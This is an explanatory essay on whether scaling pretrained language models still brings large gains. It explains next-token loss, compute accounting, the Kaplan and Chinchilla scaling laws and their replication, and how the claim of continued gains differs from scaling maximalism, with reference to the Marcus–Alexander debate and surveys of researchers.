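# Whether scaling pretrained language models still has large gains ahead, and how that claim differs from scaling maximalism

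## What pretraining is and what it means to scale it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, code and other data, and adjust it until it predicts the next piece well. Later stages turn the network into a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Since about 2020, AI companies have made their pretraining runs much larger, and over the same years the models have become much more capable. Researchers disagree about whether still larger runs would bring further large gains, and about whether they would be enough to reach human-level AI without any new ideas. Both disputes depend on what pretraining measures, what it costs and what people mean by "scaling" it.

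### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before it reaches the model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It split their 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

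At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything, which is why the training data can run to trillions of tokens.

For example, a model might assign the following invented probabilities to the actual next tokens in the phrase "There is no doubt", where each word is one token.

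| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| no | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| doubt | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The right-hand column adds up to 2.303, and dividing by three gives an average of about 0.77. This average is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the textbook author Raschka (2026) uses the same calculation to explain OpenAI's published measurements. Raising the number e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

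The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A correct token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. No model could bring the loss down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, the opening "Dear" in a stranger's letter doesn't determine which name comes next. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss, and nobody knows exactly how large it is for a given body of text.

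Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, calculates how a slight change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect the loss, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A standard run by Kaplan and colleagues took 250,000 steps, with 512 passages of 1,024 tokens in each batch. They also measured the loss on 660 million tokens kept out of training, since a model might do well on familiar text by memorizing it.

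A loss figure is hard to interpret unless you know which text and tokenizer were used. In the example above, the model gave the three-token continuation a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, and its loss was 0.77. If a second model gave the same words the same probability, but its tokenizer cut them into two tokens, it would predict the text equally well and have a loss of 1.15, because loss is averaged over the tokens. The same model will also usually have a lower loss on program code than on conversation, because code is more regular. Comparisons between losses are therefore safest when one group has measured all the models on the same held-out data.

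A model learns grammar, chemistry and arithmetic during pretraining only because they help it predict text. For example, knowing the boiling point of ethanol helps it predict a sentence that is about to state it. But the loss is an average over every token, including the dull ones, and does not correspond to any task that a user wants done.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Three quantities describe the size of a pretraining run. The parameter count, N, is the number of adjustable values in the network. The training token count, D, is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations the run takes, usually measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as single multiplications or additions).

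The approximation C = 6ND relates the three. Kaplan and colleagues derive it by counting operations. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2N operations. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

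The standard example is Chinchilla, a model from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It has 70 billion parameters, and they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

A machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would take almost 19 years to do this. Developers finish such runs in weeks or months by dividing the work among thousands of chips.

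The approximation is good enough for comparing runs, but not for exact accounting of compute. It leaves out the operations that relate each token to the others in the passage. In a network of GPT-2's shape processing 1,024 tokens at a time, these operations add about 5% to the compute for the forward pass, and their share rises with the length of the passage. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, N has to count only the parameters each token uses. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded from N the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers the network works on, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The difference is small in very large models.

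Under this formula, doubling the parameters and halving the tokens leaves C unchanged, so the same compute can train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more. Researchers have to find the best split by experiment, and their answer has already changed once, which also changed what "scaling" meant.

### What happens after pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If someone types in a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, because the web text it was trained on includes many quizzes and exam papers.

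Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers commonly start by fine-tuning the model on a much smaller collection of requests and good answers, often with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers of its own, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a second model that imitates human preferences, or a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation comes out right. Much of the training for long step-by-step reasoning relies on mechanical checks.

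Raschka says roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model, with its tools and files) lets it apply the knowledge to a task. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, makes nearly the same division in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the post in which the company published its pretraining losses. In his account, pretraining creates latent capabilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning elicit them. He calls this a simplified view and adds that progress in methods can blur the distinction between the phases. Calling this elicitation also assumes that the abilities were already in the base model.

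Turning a model into a product involves further choices. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company can offer it to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

A model also uses computation when it answers, called inference compute. The parameters no longer change at this stage, so each token requires only a forward pass, about 2N operations. A model of Chinchilla's size that wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered would use about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, if we again ignore the computation that relates tokens to each other. Chinchilla's training used as much compute as about 42 million answers of that length. A single answer therefore uses very little compute compared with training, but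 a popular product can easily use more compute to answer its users than its developer used to train the model.

More inference compute can produce a better answer from the same model. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or generate many answers from which a checker picks the best. Neither method changes the model's parameters or improves its loss. OpenAI notes in its post that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. A user cannot tell from a better answer alone whether it came from a better base model, more post-training or a longer chain of reasoning.

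### From GPT-2 to the models of late 2026

By Pachocki's account, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 (2020) could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5 became the basis of the original ChatGPT in 2022, and GPT-4 (2023) was good enough at step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI began to train for it directly. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026), the resulting reasoning models have been central to capability gains for the last two years. Three companies released new frontier models in November 2026. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th (Riley, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*, 2026). Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) describes Gemini 4 Carbon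 as the company's most powerful model.

### How the meaning of "scaling" moved

Kaplan and colleagues used "scale" for parameters, data and compute together. But they suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The large models of the next two years followed this pattern, and in practice scaling a model meant giving it more parameters.

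| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 28 billion (estimate) | 19 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

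*Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives the token estimate for GPT-2, and Hoffmann and colleagues list the sizes and token counts of the four later models. The last two columns are calculated from these figures. Hoffmann and colleagues give a training budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepMind's Gopher, so the approximation is about an eighth too low for that model. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained on about eleven times as many tokens. MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, has triple GPT-3's parameters but was trained on slightly less text.

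Hoffmann and colleagues revised the earlier advice on how to divide compute between parameters and training tokens. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher.

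After Chinchilla, "scaling" meant data at least as much as parameters. Many developers trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter to save compute at inference. A model with a quarter of the parameters needs about a quarter as much compute for every token it reads or writes, so a company that expects heavy use may prefer to train a small model for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 minimizes only the training loss for a fixed training budget.

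Developers also began to use "scaling" for improvements to the data, such as filtering out poor pages, writing synthetic examples, or raising the share of code and mathematics. These changes can help a great deal, but they do not make a run larger. They are part of the recipe, which is everything about a training run except its size: the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for changing the parameters), the selection of data and the settings.

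With reasoning models, the meaning of "scaling" broadened again to include reinforcement learning and inference compute. In its report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes a "simple scaling approach" to pretraining and a separate reinforcement learning system designed to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps. Someone who said in 2026 that scaling was still working might have meant either of these, or models that reason for longer before they answer.

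These meanings of scaling differ in how well researchers can predict the results. In pretraining, researchers can forecast the loss from parameters, tokens or compute with fitted formulas called scaling laws, as long as the training recipe stays fixed. No formula for reinforcement learning is as widely accepted, so the regularity of pretraining losses doesn't by itself support a forecast about reasoning models.

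From here on, "scaling" without a qualifier means increasing compute, parameters and data in pretraining. More reinforcement learning counts as scaling post-training, and longer reasoning counts as scaling inference compute. When pretraining compute, parameters and data don't increase together, compute is usually the best single measure of a run's size. By that measure, Gopher and Chinchilla are about the same size, although Gopher has four times as many parameters.

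## Three claims about scaling and how they differ

A researcher who says that scaling works may mean only the gains claim, that the next, larger pretraining run will produce a much better model. Someone else may mean scaling maximalism, the claim that larger runs of the same kind are all that human-level AI requires. Many people hold a view between the two, the gains-plus-advance claim, that larger runs will keep improving models and that at least one new method will add to those improvements. People on both sides of the debate often argue for one of these claims with evidence that bears on another.

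### Range, measure and goal

To test any of the claims, you need to know how much larger the models will be and how to measure their improvement. To test maximalism, you also need to know what goal scaling is supposed to reach.

| Claim | Range of scale | Measure | What its holders expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains claim | Up to 100 times the pretraining compute of the largest runs of late 2026, with more parameters and data to match | Success on a broad, fixed set of useful tasks, with the same recipe and post-training | An improvement about as large as earlier scale-ups of the same proportion brought |
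| Gains-plus-advance claim | The same | The same, plus the difference a new method makes at equal compute | The same improvement, and more on top from at least one further advance in method |
| Scaling maximalism | Any compute and data that could come to exist this century | Whether the system reaches human-level AI or, in another version, solves practically every important problem | Methods in use at a stated date will reach the goal with no new idea |

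Developers have taken a step of this size before. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) wrote a debate between an invented believer in scaling and a skeptic, and the believer puts the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at a factor of 100. The range matters because someone can reasonably expect large gains from ten times the compute but doubt that they would continue up to 10,000 times.

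Whether gains look steady can depend on the measure. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), uses a formula fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller relatives:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.048), or 0.80, wherever the model starts. So the formula predicts 1.39 at a hundred times GPT-3's compute and 1.11 at ten thousand times. Both steps cut the loss by 20%, but in absolute terms the cuts shrink from 0.34 to 0.28. One person can call these gains steady and another can call them diminishing, and both will have done the arithmetic correctly.

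The definitions therefore use success on tasks instead. Task scores have a maximum, so the set of tasks has to include some that are still hard for the best models. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, for example, so a later model cannot gain another 40 percentage points on it.

Scaling maximalism, the claim that existing methods will suffice, needs a date because those methods change. In 2022 they were the methods behind models like GPT-3, but by 2026 they included reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. If "existing methods" always means whatever developers currently use, maximalism can never turn out false, because every new idea becomes an existing method once it works.

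Claims about scaling also differ in what they expect it to achieve. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* (May 2022), describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good, resourceful and wide-ranging as human intelligence. "Human-level AI" is used in that sense here. In Fortune (2025), he quoted a commentary that set a far higher target, a superintelligence that could beat the whole of human civilization at every cognitive task. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked instead about important problems in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software. Someone could expect scaling to solve every problem in translation and search without expecting it to produce AGI.

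### What follows from each claim

The claim that scaling still has large gains ahead does not imply scaling maximalism. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (June 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a benchmark of every reasoning problem you might give a human. If GPT-2 solved 20% and GPT-3 solved 40%, he asks, why shouldn't some later GPT reach 100%?

Scores that rise with each model might eventually reach 100%. But suppose a fifth of the problems need an ability that this kind of training never produces. Successive models could then score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and improve no further. Until the improvement stopped, nobody could tell this series from one on its way to 100%. The gains claim would be true for two more steps after GPT-3, but maximalism would be false. Marcus makes the same point in a later 2022 essay, where he argues that years of improvement on some measures do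 not entail that scale is all we need.

The claims can differ because of cost, even if scaling could eventually produce every ability. Patel's skeptic estimates that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ FLOP, which is eleven tenfold increases over Chinchilla. A person could expect a fair return from each increase and still doubt that anyone will pay for all of them.

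Maximalism also doesn't strictly entail the gains claim. If present models were already close to human level, a few scale-ups with disappointing gains might be enough to reach it. In practice, most people who think scaling will suffice also expect large gains from the next run. Evidence that gains are shrinking therefore counts against maximalism unless models are already very near human level. Continued gains would support maximalism much less, because they wouldn't show that models will improve at every ability human-level performance requires.

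The words "plus an advance" can also mean two things. The advance might only reduce the compute needed to reach human-level AI, for example from 10,000 times today's amount to ten times. That is compatible with maximalism, because present methods would also get there with enough compute. Or the advance might be necessary because no attainable amount of compute would be enough without it, in which case maximalism is false.

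In both cases, an outside observer would see a company add a new method and build the system. Finding out whether the new method was necessary would require also scaling the old one by a factor of 10,000, and nobody would have a reason to pay for that. So even the arrival of human-level AI might not settle whether maximalism was true.

### An argument in four premises

The argument for gains plus an advance has four premises:

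1. Loss keeps falling as pretraining runs grow.
2. Lower loss brings useful abilities.
3. Developers can still obtain much more compute and data.
4. A further advance in method adds to what scaling delivers.

The premises about loss, ability and inputs support the gains claim, and the premise about a further advance supports the rest of the conclusion. None of the four is about human-level AI, so a maximalist who accepted them all would still have to show that scaling produces every ability human-level AI requires, at an achievable scale.

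Any of the premises could fail while the others hold. For example, loss might fall without much benefit to users. Patel's skeptic objects that models already beat humans at predicting the next token, and that nobody cares about this for its own sake. The believer replies that scores on benchmarks such as MMLU rise reliably with scale, and the skeptic answers that most of the questions on these benchmarks test memory.

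The premise about inputs might fail because there is too little data. With Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes C = 120N². A run of 10³⁵ FLOP would then need about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ parameters and 5.8 × 10¹⁷ tokens, roughly 400,000 times as many tokens as Chinchilla was trained on. The skeptic concludes that developers are short of data by a factor of about 100,000. That shortage applies to his very distant target of 10³⁵ FLOP, whereas a hundredfold increase in compute at the same ratio needs only ten times the data.

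An advance might also add nothing. A method that improves a small model can lose its advantage in a large one, or spending the same money on scale might have brought a bigger improvement. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern gives the example of automated search for better network architectures. He concludes that researchers wasted their compute on it and would have done better to scale up a standard model. The premises can fail separately, so each needs testing.

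### How strong a claim Gwern makes

According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s looked for progress in new architectures. Gwern was highly skeptical of scaling's advocates when he first became interested in AI in 2004, but after GPT-3 he wrote that they had been right and he had been wrong.

His "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have found an architecture that scales, such as self-attention, the mechanism GPT models use to relate tokens to each other, they can simply train larger networks. More sophisticated behavior will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. He contrasts this with a "weak scaling hypothesis", which he attributes to DeepMind. On that view, researchers have to invent the right algorithms for AGI piece by piece, much as if they were copying the modules of a mammalian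 brain, though each piece would still improve with scale.

Gwern uses an example about pronouns to explain how text prediction could lead to understanding. Choosing between "he" and "she" at random, instead of always correctly, would raise a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Tiny reductions in loss late in training can therefore reflect real understanding. By his figures, humans achieve a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, and he argues that a model that predicted every text as well as a person would have to understand what the person understands.

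He adds that this argument had never convinced him on its own. It shows what an excellent predictor would have to know, but not that an affordable training run would produce one. Training might need more text than exists, for example, or the model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3 kept to the predicted curve and learned new tasks from a few examples.

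The strong hypothesis is close to scaling maximalism, since Gwern presents scale as the secret of AGI. But he doesn't say how much compute this would take, and he means simple learning methods applied to diverse experience, with text prediction as only one such method. His claims about the GPT models are weaker. Asked whether GPT is part of AGI, he answers "Not the whole picture, but a big part." He expects pretrained models to become components of larger systems, and imagines one as the backbone of an agent that learns and plans through reinforcement learning. He thinks a further 100- to 1,000-fold scale-up is likely, but says he doesn't know which abilities it would bring. So Gwern asserts something close to the gains claim and finds a broad form of maximalism increasingly plausible, but he does not claim that pretraining on text would be enough.

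He overstates the evidence when he writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, but the formula for GPT-3 uses natural logarithms, as Kaplan and colleagues do. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. Even this comparison uses losses measured on two different bodies of text.

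### Where the term "scaling maximalism" came from

In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a research executive at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the game was over and that AI was "all about scale now". Marcus responded with *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, which called this view "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but conceded that the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that bigger models alone would not be enough. De Freitas's list of remaining work included greater efficiency, smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". Some of these could well require new ideas, so de Freitas may never have held the strict form of the view.

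In a later essay that year, Marcus wrote that people generally called the hypothesis scaling maximalism, which he described as the idea that AGI might arise from larger scale without fundamental new innovation. Michael and colleagues also used the term in 2022 when reporting their survey.

Marcus thought maximalism might fail because there might not be enough data or compute, or because some important tasks might not improve with scale. A shortage of data or compute would make the goal unreachable in practice, even if a large enough run would have reached it. A task that does not improve with scale would be a deeper problem. His example was a test of implied meaning, in which a model has to work out that "I wore gloves" means "no" in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" The best model scored 80.6%, and scale had made little difference for most models. Marcus suggested that a ceiling of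 about 80% on even one task like this could be "game over" for scaling, but the best score from a single year can't establish a ceiling.

After the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, Marcus declared scaling maximalism finished in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*. He cited prominent researchers who had come to doubt it and business surveys that found poor returns on generative AI. Neither refutes the claim that scaling still has large gains ahead, because the doubts are evidence about opinion and the returns depend partly on how companies use the models. The headline of Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) combines the gains claim with doubts about maximalism. The doubters in that article include Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

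### Marcus and Alexander put numbers on it

Marcus and Alexander debated the question in public in June 2022, beginning with image generators. In *My Bet*, Alexander predicted that a slightly better language model would fix most of the silly mistakes made by DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. He later pointed out that newer versions of GPT had fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed in older ones. In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but saw no sign that it had acquired a model of the world. He offered to bet that he and a colleague would need only a day with GPT-4 to find many failures of physical and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

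In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander then questioned whether such failures reveal a missing component. He asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had put to GPT-3, and she got 73% right, compared with the model's 63%. Adults reason better than children without having an extra brain region, so he thought the ability to model the world might develop gradually as a network grows. One child's answers to a short list of questions can only illustrate this possibility, and Alexander put his confidence at "close to 50-50".

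In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus said he had no doubt that language models had at least a little more headroom, and that "the real controversy is whether that's enough." This concedes less than the gains claim, but it moved the dispute to maximalism. He pointed to BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests whose 442 authors had concluded that some of the problems would need new approaches rather than scale alone. He also said he would post a video admitting he had been wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

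Alexander set both men's probabilities side by side in *Open Thread 228*. The figure for descent from deep learning comes from his earlier essay.

| Statement about the first AGI | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| It will descend in some important way from the deep learning that produced GPT-3 | 90% | No figure |
| It will do without the kind of symbol manipulation that Marcus favors | 66% | 20% |
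| It will involve no further paradigm shift | 40% | 10% |

Alexander's 40% is for a weaker claim than maximalism, so the gap does not show a disagreement about maximalism. He allowed the future system to differ from the models of 2022 about as much as those differed from the models of 2015. The transformer, the architecture behind every GPT model, dates from 2017, so a new architecture of similar importance could arrive without making him lose the bet.

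Marcus also read Alexander's forecasts as claims about what AI needs. He compared his own 90% chance that AI needs a shift with the 60% he took Alexander to suggest. But Alexander had forecast what the first AGI would contain, and developers might well include a useful new method that they could have done without. A maximalist who expected this could have given the same 60%.

They also had no precise definition of a paradigm shift. Marcus thought a system should count as one if the language model was only one component, alongside a memory that stores and retrieves explicit statements. By that standard, a change in the software around a model might be a paradigm shift even if pretraining stayed the same.

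By 2026 Alexander thought less depended on the answer. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs another advance as big as the transformer, which was then nine years old. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. In a common form of the rule, the probability that no such advance has come after t more years is 9/(9 + t), which gives his figures of an even chance of an advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. He also argues that the companies could quickly apply their existing compute to the new method, so progress would continue at much the same rate.

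This is the gains-plus-advance view, with the advance treated as necessary, and it shows that someone can give up maximalism without expecting AGI any later. A weakness of the estimate is that the rule concerns any advance of a certain size, and the next one might not be the one that AGI needs.

### What researchers believed

Marcus described scaling maximalism in 2022 as extremely popular, and in 2025 he called it the dominant view of the last half decade. Michael and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers about it in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly, with about 32 disputed statements, or decline to take a side. They also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years.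 The published results cover only these 327, about 5% of all researchers with that publication record.

One statement was that existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% of those who took a side agreed. On average, respondents expected 47% to agree, and no other question in the survey had a larger gap between predicted and actual agreement. The sample was not representative. For example, 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 73% worked in academia. But these biases would have to be very large to turn 17% into a majority. Maximalism may have been more popular among executives and investors than among the researchers surveyed.

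Anyone who could think of a single important exception had to disagree with the maximalist statement, so the result is weak evidence about the gains claim. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward AGI, so at least 40% or so must have agreed with this while rejecting maximalism. About half thought that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, and about half thought the same of built-in assumptions designed by experts. These respondents considered an advance necessary for such problems.

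The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a newer survey in its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. In that survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The two surveys should not be read as a trend, because the AAAI asked different people about a different goal, and by then "current approaches" included reasoning models that did not exist in 2022. Both surveys also predate the models of 2026.

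### Applying the definitions

Someone might expect a tenfold larger model to be much better but still unable to learn on the job the way a new employee does. This person accepts the gains claim, at least for a factor of ten. They reject maximalism only if they also think that no attainable scale would supply the missing ability. *A Bear Case*, a set of predictions about AI progress, comes close to this position. It predicts that pretraining will continue to bring progress but that no known avenue will be sufficient for AGI. That progress could be slower than before, so predicting it is not quite the same as accepting the gains claim.

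Learning on the job also shows why people have to agree on what counts as a new idea before they bet. Gwern predicted in 2022 that continual learning would happen if a model just kept training after its release. In a note added in 2025, he wrote that research still supported this but nobody yet used it in practice. If it works, a maximalist can say that developers only left the old training algorithm running, while a critic can call it a change of method.

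Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that developers must push scaling to the maximum, and also that AGI may need further breakthroughs. Anyone who accepts the gains claim has reason to push scaling, whether or not they accept maximalism. If scaling provides a large part of what AGI requires, a company should pursue it even if it can't provide everything. By saying "may", Hassabis leaves open whether further breakthroughs are necessary or only helpful. He is best described as supporting the gains claim and undecided about maximalism.

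Other people count every new training method as scaling. In December 2024, many commentators were saying that scaling had hit a wall. Willison (2024), a programmer and widely read blogger, summarized an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl about the new consensus that "model scaling" was dead and "inference scaling" had taken over. A few days later he quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, on OpenAI's new reasoning model o3. Clark granted that larger models were bringing smaller improvements on hard benchmarks, but he held that scaling was continuing if you also counted the compute a model uses after training.

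Alexander's 2026 essay lists the same development (chain of thought and extra compute at inference) among the landmark discoveries that led to modern language models. Both descriptions are reasonable, because someone had to work out how to train a model to reason at length before developers could scale the result. But a maximalist who said in 2022 that GPT-3's methods would suffice can't use Clark's description to claim they were right, because o3 departed from those methods.

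## Whether prediction error keeps falling with scale

The case for large remaining gains starts from the premise that loss keeps falling as pretraining runs grow. Much of the public evidence for that premise comes from scaling laws. In the two best-known laws, from 2020 and 2022, loss falls smoothly with scale, but the two imply very different amounts of remaining improvement.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

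Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law in each measure of size, provided the other measures weren't limiting performance. The last column of the table follows from their exponents.

| What limits the model | Formula for the loss | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
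| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | About 9,000 times |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | About 1,500 times |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | About 1 million times |

In a power law, equal proportional increases in the input bring equal proportional changes in the result. For example, each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from it at the upper end, but noted that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss."

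Their formulas have no term for irreducible loss, so with enough compute the predicted loss approaches zero. Hoffmann and colleagues added the missing term in their law for Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The last two terms together are the reducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

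Each term shrinks only if its own input, parameters or data, grows. For Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.163. Adding parameters without limit would remove the other 0.083 of reducible loss but leave the 0.163. So under this law, progress continues only if developers can obtain more data as well as more compute.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier advice to spend most extra compute on parameters partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and the final loss is lowest when this decline ends as the training data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and took some losses from partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Runs planned for those shorter lengths would have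 done better, so the figures from Kaplan and colleagues understated how well a model can do with less data. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of those behind the Chinchilla law had more than 500 million.

Later researchers found further causes, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarizes. Porian and colleagues closed the gap by correcting for three differences: the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warmup phase at the start of training, and whether the optimizer's settings were tuned for each scale. Pearce and Song attributed much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embedding parameters out of N. The 2025 paper also varied the Chinchilla analysis and found that Chinchilla's advice still held.

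Both sides agreed that loss falls with scale, but disputed how to divide compute. Their dispute shows that a curve can look smooth over many orders of magnitude and still lead to bad advice.

### What a hundredfold step buys

Suppose a developer multiplied Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens by ten each, which takes 100 times the compute. The published constants give:

- **Chinchilla:** 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94
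- **Ten times each:** 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

The reducible loss halves, from about 0.25 to 0.12, but the total loss falls by only about 6%, because most of it is irreducible.

These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot. They left out five outliers, which were models trained on very little data for their size, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

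The original fit had two faults. First, b was rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens. Second, the fitting program averaged the runs' errors instead of adding them up, which made the errors so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. A lead author on the Chinchilla paper confirmed this explanation.

| Constants | Irreducible loss (E) | Reducible loss, Chinchilla | Reducible loss, ten times each | Fall in total loss |
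|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 0.247 | 0.124 | 6.3% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.227 | 0.113 | 6.0% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.157 | 0.069 | 4.4% |

With the replication's constants, the step removes more than half of the reducible loss, but the reducible loss is smaller than with the original rounded constants. A model of unlimited size trained on unlimited data would have a loss 8% below Chinchilla's using the replication's constants, compared with 13% using the original ones.

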